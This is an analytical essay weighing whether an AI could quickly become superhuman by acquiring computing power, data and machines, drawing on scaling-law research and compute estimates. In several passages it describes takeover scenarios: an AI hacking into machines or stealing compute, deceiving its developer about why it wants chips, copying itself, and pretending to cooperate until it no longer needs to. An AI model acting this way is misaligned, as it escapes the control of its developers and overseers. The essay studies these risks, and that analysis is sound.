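# Could an advanced AI become superhuman by rapidly acquiring computing power, data and machines?

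## The argument and its five premises

According to the resource-acquisition argument, a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system could quickly become superhuman by gaining control of more computing power, data and physical machines. These resources would make it more capable, which would help it gain still more resources. If each round took days or weeks, the system could overtake the best human experts, and then large organisations of them, before anyone had organised a response. Versions of the idea go back to the early 1960s, usually as part of a broader argument about self-improving machines.

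The argument needs five premises:

1. Returns: extra computing power, data or machines make an AI system substantially more capable.
2. Supply: the extra resources already exist, or someone can make them soon.
3. Access: an AI could get control of them.
4. Motive: the AI, or a person directing it, would try.
5. Speed: all of this could outpace any response by developers, companies and governments.

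The argument for a fast route to superhuman capability fails if any of the five premises is false. If extra chips added little capability, an AI would gain little by seizing every data centre on Earth. If they added a lot but took three years to manufacture, people would have three years to notice. Even if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the argument as a whole would have only about a one-in-three chance. If the argument failed, an AI might still become superhuman by a slower version of this route, which doesn't need the speed premise, or through better software alone.

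Writers define "fast" differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to something radically beyond it. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of a series of reading guides to the book, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The speed premise compares how quickly an AI acquires resources with how quickly people can respond, so no fixed number of days settles it. A month is little time for a legislature to respond, but a cloud company can close a customer's account in an afternoon.

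### Compute, data and physical systems

Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. In training, a developer uses data to set a model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to carry out a long task. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also use compute for research. The research group Epoch AI calls the growth of compute for training and research a crucial ingredient of better AI in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

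An AI that gained new chips could use them for inference, which means running its current model, or for training a successor. Inference helps immediately, because the same model can run in more copies or work longer on each problem. Training a successor takes longer and may fail, but it can produce a better model.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents (H100e) instead of simply counting them. One H100e is the rated processing speed of one H100, an AI chip from Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put their combined computing power at 2 million H100e, or 2.5 for each chip. The number of TPUs had grown by about 65 percent in a quarter while their computing power had doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful. The unit doesn't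 measure memory or the links between chips, so 10,000 H100e scattered across a thousand offices would be much worse for training a large model than the same amount in one hall. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave the world total in January 2026 as more than 15 million H100e. Those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses.

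Data means anything a system can learn from, such as text, images, recordings, measurements, experimental results, and records of its own attempts at a task. An AI can copy some of this data in seconds, but other data does not exist until somebody runs an experiment.

Physical systems include robots, laboratories, factories and people who act on instructions. People are included because an AI without a body can get physical work done if someone will do it for pay or because they believe the request is legitimate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertise a 72-hour turnaround, and builds its first molecular tools from the proteins they send back.

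*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. A chemist with a laboratory, for example, can solve problems that the same chemist could not solve without one. On this view, a laboratory adds to an AI's capability by increasing its techne, even if the model itself has not changed.

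### What "superhuman" means

Superhuman capability means outperforming the best human experts, or large organisations of them, across most kinds of work. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was superhuman at Go but does not meet this definition because it could do nothing else.

Other writers set a higher standard. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Bostrom set a still higher standard for what he called cognitive superpowers, such as hacking or strategy. *Superintelligence 8*, another of Grace's guides, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An argument that an AI could surpass the best expert may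 fall well short of showing that it could gain such a superpower.

Bostrom also described three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Extra chips lead most directly to the collective form, since whoever controls them can start more copies of the same model. It is harder to say whether they also lead to the quality form, and much of the dispute over the returns premise is about this question.

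Power over the world also doesn't grow in proportion to capability. In a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the largest increases in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had likened the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

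### More resources and better software

An AI system can improve without gaining anything from outside. If a better model replaces the old one on the same 1,000 chips, the quality of each answer rises. This is software improvement, and it is also self-improvement if the AI did the work itself. Adding chips is resource acquisition. With 10,000 chips, ten times as many copies of the old model can run, but no copy is cleverer than before.

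Ten times as many chips won't necessarily produce ten times the results. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching would be only slightly faster than one. Extra copies of an AI help far more with jobs that split into independent parts, such as checking a million molecules in simulation.

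Bostrom put hardware and software into a single equation, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). He judged recalcitrance separately for each input. For hardware it might be low, because a project could buy orders of magnitude more. For what he called content it might be very low, because a machine could read what humanity has already written. For algorithms he found it hard to judge, because only one insight might be missing. As Grace notes, the equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on the values put into it.

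The two kinds of improvement reinforce each other. Human and machine researchers need chips to test ideas, so extra compute speeds up the search for better software. Better software in turn gets more work out of the same chips, so an algorithm that halves the compute a task needs has the same effect on that task as doubling the number of chips. A more capable model can also earn more money to buy chips. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) listed acquiring resources, using them efficiently and improving itself as separate tendencies of an idealised rational system, and argued that such a system would keep improving itself as its resources grew.

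Yudkowsky treated both as parts of one problem, the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, the factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. For AI, the matching quantity is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In Yudkowsky's pessimistic case, an amount of work w yields only log(w) of improvement, so reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon levels off. He leaned the other way, arguing that human ancestors made large cognitive gains without exponentially growing evolutionary effort.

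There is still good reason to weigh evidence about resources and software separately. Chips have owners, use electricity and appear on invoices, while a better training method may have none of these outward signs. Rapid progress in software is also no evidence that an AI could get hold of a data centre.

### Three ways to get resources

An AI can get resources from its developer, buy them, or take them without permission. People often state the argument only for theft, which makes it more dramatic but easier to dismiss, since someone who trusts computer security can reject it without considering the other two routes.

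AI developers routinely acquire more computing power for their systems as part of ordinary business. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grew about fourfold a year across 2024 and 2025. OpenAI reportedly rents most of it on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. This growth did not require any AI to want more computing power. Bostrom expected developers to supply even more to a system near human level, because it would attract more interest and investment. When the developer supplies the resources, the premises about access and motive are almost automatically met, and the argument rests on the premises about returns, supply and speed.

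However, a developer that provides the chips also decides what runs on them and can switch them off. An AI could become superhuman in this way and still be under supervision, so this plausible route to superhuman capability does not by itself lead to a loss of human control. Bostrom's takeover scenario explains the loss of control by adding a period of covert preparation, in which the AI pretends to cooperate until it no longer needs to.

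An AI that buys resources needs an income, which is why Bostrom counted economic productivity among the superpowers. It also needs a seller, and few companies have much computing power to sell. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest of the data-centre owners known as hyperscalers, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies do not rent out all of it.

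Taking resources means hacking into computers, stealing money to rent them, or running on a company's machines without its knowledge. In these cases, the argument depends mostly on the access premise. It is less clear whether an AI has taken resources when it gets them by deception. If it lies to its developer about why it needs more chips, the developer has agreed to the transfer but not to what the AI will do with them. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder together as methods of acquiring resources.

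### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed a mechanism in a 1965 paper. An ultraintelligent machine would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In that passage, the machines improve through design alone, without acquiring more resources.

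In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed that people should teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good added that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, but people could get round this by letting it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger". The machines would also design simple robots, whose "brains" would probably sit in the central machines. In this early version of the resource-acquisition argument, people hand the resources over. Good also raised a doubt about the returns to size, wondering in a note whether a real or artificial brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can, though other explanations for the limits of human intelligence seemed more acceptable to him. He guessed that all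 this would arrive in 1978.

Omohundro contributed the premise about motive. *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. In the transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*, the example is a robot meant only to play chess that ends up breaking into other machines to copy itself. From about this time, the standard picture was of an AI stealing resources, although Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario has the AI "buying (or stealing)" access to far more hardware. That scenario also makes an assumption about supply, which is that the AI can make its early gains without waiting for new chip factories.

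Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came closest to presenting all five premises together. It considered buying hardware, gaining access through hacking and persuasion, and the chance that spare computing power would already exist when the right software was developed (an "overhang"). Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but that nobody could rule out a slow one. Grace was not persuaded, writing that more effort will probably go into AI once it reaches human level, but that this would fall far short of one project growing until it rivals the rest of the world in producing what it needs.

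In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016, published in *Physica Scripta* in 2017), Kaj Sotala asked how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources it would need to get there. Sotala worked mainly from research on human expertise. Experts get their skill from detailed mental models, which they build through practice and feedback. An AI might build larger models and learn from many examples in parallel, and do much of that learning from recorded data. Sotala treated computing power mostly as a possible limit on these advantages. He suggested that an AI could get around this limit by first becoming very good at mathematics and programming, then writing algorithms that did more with the hardware it had.

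Sotala judged it still plausible that an AI could become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks, mainly because Sotala found no practical lower bound on the time needed, beyond trivial physical ones. A person can accept that finding and still think such a scenario unlikely. Sotala also left out the state of technology when a general AI arrives, including narrower AI systems that people could use to detect it and react.

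## How much capability extra computing power buys

Extra computing power makes AI systems more capable, but each equal gain usually takes several times as much compute as the last. How well this supports the returns premise depends on how the chips are used. An AI that gained 10,000 H100e could train a larger model, let its current model reason longer, run more copies of it, or run more research experiments. These uses compete for the same chips. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e. About 44 percent of that went to inference, which covers both longer reasoning and extra copies, and the rest went to training and experiments.

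### Training a larger model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, over and over. Its average error on this task (the "loss") falls along a smooth curve as the developer spends more compute on training. In its simplest form the relation is

error = k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute, k is a constant and a is a small positive number. Researchers call a relation of this kind a scaling law. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, credit a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues with observing it in language models across several orders of magnitude of compute.

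If a is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. A hundred times as much cuts it by 21 percent. Halving the error takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). If a were 0.1, about a thousandfold increase would halve it.

A small cut in prediction error can go with a large change in what a model can do, so these numbers may be less discouraging than they look. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the doubling time of this horizon at 131 days since 2023 and adopts an earlier estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth and more compute for the rest. On those figures, growth in compute alone would have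 lengthened the horizon nearly threefold a year. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute would go with tasks roughly four to six times as long. This is a crude inference from separate datasets, and Tadepalli gives a range of 31 to 71 percent for the share due to algorithms. Still, it is better evidence for the returns premise than the error curve is, because it concerns work that people recognise.

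Training a larger model well takes more data as well as more chips. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase model size faster than the amount of training data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same pace. By that rule, an AI with a hundred times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and it would have to find or make the extra data.

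### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage in its reasoning model o3 as in the earlier o1.

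The returns look different depending on the measure. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers mathematical reasoning in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Test error fell as a power of compute, as in ordinary training, and larger models learned more from the same compute. Khatri and colleagues instead measured the share of problems that a model solved, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). They found an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

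share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, B sets how steep the curve is, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. If B is 1, a model that starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent reaches 40 percent at C_mid and 56 percent with ten times that compute. A further tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

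The ceiling can change, however. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, and larger models also had higher ceilings. An AI with a poor training method could therefore waste many chips trying to pass a limit that no amount of extra hardware would raise, when a small software correction might be enough.

In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results for agents that learn to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They tested pairs of agents on the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a lead of that size wins about four games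 out of five. The trend also let them predict the results of runs with up to a hundred times more compute. However, the best model size in Craftax did not rise steadily with compute, and they argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

There is less evidence on how much a trained model gains from reasoning for longer. A model reasons by writing intermediate text, which developers count in tokens (words or parts of words). Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stayed predictable when they let models write up to 32,768 tokens, but this is little evidence of how much the last 10,000 tokens helped. Epoch AI wrote in October 2025 that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not, however much computing power the systems ran on.

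That boundary has since moved. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at the company could finish. Longer reasoning also uses more computing power, so a model that uses ten times as many tokens on each problem can work on only a tenth as many problems with the same chips.

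### How many workers the chips could run

Running more copies of itself is the quickest way for an AI to use new chips. Epoch AI tried to estimate how many human-equivalent "digital workers" OpenAI could run in the autumn of 2025. It thought OpenAI used computing power equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could generate between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also multiplied an estimated 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, which gave 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion.

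The next step was to decide how many tokens equal one day of human work, and here the results spread out:

| Basis for one worker's day | Amount per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people an hour, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |
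| Estimated processing speed of a human brain | about 10^20 operations | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based conversions into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It mentioned the brain-based method only for comparison, as one that some earlier writers had used. (Its text calls that result about 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

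This disagreement comes almost entirely from how computing power is converted into workers, not from uncertainty about the hardware. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's total compute ran from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100e, less than a twofold spread, while the highest conversion in the table gives 800 times as many workers as the lowest. An AI that gained 10,000 H100e would get about 2,000 extra workers by the brain-based conversion, 150,000 by Epoch AI's median and 1.7 million by the conversion based on the speed of thought. The lowest figure is the size of a large research institute, and the highest is nearly as big as the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million people.

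Epoch AI also limited its count to tasks that AI systems could already do, so the 7 million workers could not have replaced 7 million employees. Newer models change this part of the estimate most. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The same number of AI workers is much more useful when each can do a quarter of the job instead of a hundredth.

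It is less clear whether the number has changed. Chan and colleagues start from about 10 trillion tokens a day at OpenAI and 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day, which comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks. This gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems. According to an estimate that Tadepalli uses, better software has been cutting the compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science by a factor of about 3.2 a year. But newer models take on longer tasks and may use more tokens on them.

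### Why more copies are not the same as a smarter system

Even the lowest of these figures is large compared with the roughly 10,000 people who worked at frontier developers when Epoch AI wrote. But a hundred times as many researchers won't make discoveries a hundred times as fast, partly because they duplicate one another's work. Economists model this by assuming that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power, λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times as fast. Copies of one model might be especially prone to duplicating work, since they start with the same knowledge and habits.

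Copies of an AI also have to coordinate. Ten workers form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and a thousand workers form almost half a million. Good worried that a large enough brain would run into problems of organisation, and this applies at least as much to a large population of copies. AI systems may cope better than people because one copy could pass on what it has learned to all the others. Epoch AI expects that this could help them pick up missing skills very quickly.

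Some steps must also wait for others. A training run for a frontier model can take three months or more, and researchers can't study the finished model until the run ends. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models of accelerating AI research leave out limits of this kind. In those models, a large enough workforce can make progress at any speed, which can't be right if some problems have to be solved in sequence.

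The main difficulty is that, for some work, more minds may not substitute for a better one. Tadepalli points out that the standard economic model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares research to picking apples. In this model, an AI agent picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but can't reach the rest. More copies would clear the lower branches sooner, but returns would then fall sharply until a more capable AI arrived.

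### How far research labour can replace compute

The remaining use of extra chips is to run research experiments. AI research needs both thinking and experiments, so the resource-acquisition argument depends heavily on how much an AI that can supply vast amounts of thinking would still need chips for experiments.

Economists answer questions like this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements and the scarce one holds back the total. A common formula for research output F from compute K and labour L is

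F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

Suppose that σ is 0.5, the weights are equal, and K and L both start at 1. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, so the formula reduces to 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), and output starts at 1. If labour increases 100-fold while compute stays fixed, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98. No number of additional researchers could raise it above 2. With σ at 1, the same increase in labour would raise output tenfold.

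Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data contain 27 observations, one per company per year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for labour.

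By this test, research labor can substitute for compute. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, for an estimated σ of 2.58. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version of the model in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

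The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate deserves much weight on its own. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should have changed it little, and it changed enormously.

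Knowing whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones would help. The reinforcement learning studies suggest that they often can, since Khatri and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both forecast their larger runs from smaller ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such forecasts, but warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to remove the bottleneck.

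The answer affects how much an AI would gain from more chips. Suppose the AI in the earlier example, with labour already at 100 and compute at 1, acquires ten times as much compute. If σ is 0.5, research output rises about ninefold. If σ is 2.58, it rises by only about 30 percent, because the extra labour had already made up for most of the compute shortage. More compute therefore helps an AI most when σ is low, which is also when better software alone helps least. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only intelligence explosion (runaway progress from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips) is implausible in that case. To improve quickly, an AI would then need chips that somebody else owns or has yet to make, and the argument would depend much more on the supply and access premises.

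If research progress depends on near-frontier experiments, the AI gains from new chips only if it uses them to run more of these experiments. If it instead enlarges its flagship model in proportion to its total computing power, each near-frontier experiment grows too, and it can run no more of them than it could at the start.

### A model of efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper addresses the difference between more workers and better workers, which the apple-picking comparison raises. It distinguishes two ways AI can contribute to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Tasks are complements, so the ones AI can't do limit how much the others contribute.

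This puts a ceiling on what extra chips can achieve. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited compute can't raise research output above

human-only output × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between different research tasks. At the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about six times human-only output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 percent. For an AI that can do half of AI research, then, a thousand data centres would be little better than a few. The same data centres could be transformative a year later, with no change in the chips.

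For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, AI capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Efficiency gains alone eventually leave progress limited by the tasks only humans can do, while capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks without adding any workers. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed 1. The capability ratio is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), but the efficiency ratio is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), so a doubling of research effort makes AI barely efficient enough to support the next doubling. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of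 published evidence.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. The model's effective workforce is efficiency multiplied by physical compute, so acquiring compute would ease the constraint most likely to limit progress. A single acquisition would boost progress but not make it self-sustaining, because the two ratios don't depend on the number of chips; that would require the supply of chips to keep growing.

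The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. It also assumes that people always remain necessary for some share of the research, however small, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient. Leaving out compute for experiments probably makes an explosion look easier than it is, and the other two simplifications may make it look harder.

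### The objection from diminishing returns

Thorstad objects more broadly to the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which he thinks assumes implausible rates of growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy discoveries are made first, and later ones take more work. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014 took enormous increases in research, because the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

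He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Thorstad notes that scaling laws also fit this pattern. An earlier version of the paper, the 2022 working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applied the point to Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might improve rapidly by running on more hardware. Thorstad replied that decades of hardware growth had not produced astronomical gains, and that many experts expected that growth to slow.

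I think the historical evidence is good, but part of the second argument depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of winning by about four each time, even though it sounds linear and modest when expressed in Elo points.

A developer can buy more chips even when transistor density grows more slowly. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI.

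The reply to the fishing argument is that, although ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers might grow fast enough to outweigh this. Chan and colleagues use a model in which λ measures the returns to extra research labour, as before, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, every improvement in software also enlarges the workforce, and progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

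This does answer Thorstad, but the answer is fragile. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1. The calculation also uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Whitfill and Wu and Tadepalli all assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below the threshold, although estimating β under that limit might lower it too. The historical data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on chips.

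The resource-acquisition argument also requires less growth than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An AI that is already close to the best human experts might need only an advance of that size to overtake them, and a few more tenfold increases in compute could be enough. Whether it could get that compute quickly depends on how many suitable chips are idle or could be switched from other work.

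## Whether spare computing power is waiting to be used

A compute overhang exists if the world already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems when somebody develops the software for one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with the case where the software arrives while the hardware it needs is still expensive, so the first powerful systems stay rare for a time. An overhang would largely satisfy the supply premise, because the AI could expand before anyone built another factory or power station.

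The spare chips could come from three sources. Some sit idle in storage or in data centres that don't have enough work for them. Others are doing work that is less valuable than running an advanced AI would be. The rest were used to train the new system and can run copies of it once training ends.

### Whether software or hardware comes last

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that missing ideas might hold AI back while chips kept getting cheaper. Once researchers found the last missing idea, a project could run vast numbers of copies of the AI at great speed on existing hardware. This was one of his reasons for thinking the transition to superintelligence could be fast.

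The researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had already worked out when this would happen. Their paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from a popular argument that cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain would lead to human-level software within about two decades. Critics replied that having good hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the program. Sandberg's summary of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), works out what follows from each view.

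If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such AI will run on something close to the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so the AI can expand only as fast as they get more hardware. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving after it became good enough. Suppose the stock of chips triples every year and the crucial insight comes five years after that point. There would then be room for 3^5, or 243, times as many copies as when the hardware first became good enough. Sandberg concluded that advanced AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

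This reasoning treats the hardware needed to create an AI and the hardware needed to run it as the same quantity. For current models they are very different. Training a model on one token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one. A model that learned from 15 trillion tokens in three months could therefore write about 45 trillion in the next three months on the same chips, or 500 billion a day. At 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day, the figure that Chan and colleagues use, this equals the output of a million researchers. The real number would be lower, because a chip that is generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Even so, developers can be short of hardware for training and still have plenty for running the result. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point in *Isn't it important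 to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*

A developer would gain less from this than the example suggests, because it already runs other models for its customers and never puts all its chips into one training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. If it moved all its research compute to inference, it could run about twice as many copies. Finishing a single training run would free much less compute, because most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

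### What the chips are doing now

Critics of Bostrom doubted that anyone would leave useful hardware unused. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that researchers would already be running a promising AI near the limit of the available hardware, so an overhang of spare hardware would mean they had willingly passed up available gains. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, Grace thought that any overhang had probably been used up already and would happen only once anyway.

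Chip counts allow a test of this objection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e, well above the 15 million reported that January. About 16 million were operating, if chips take three months on average to go from sale to use. The September 2026 estimates for the five developers with the most compute are:

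| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

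Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the operating total. If chips took six months to go into service, only 12 million H100e would have been operating, and their share would be about half.

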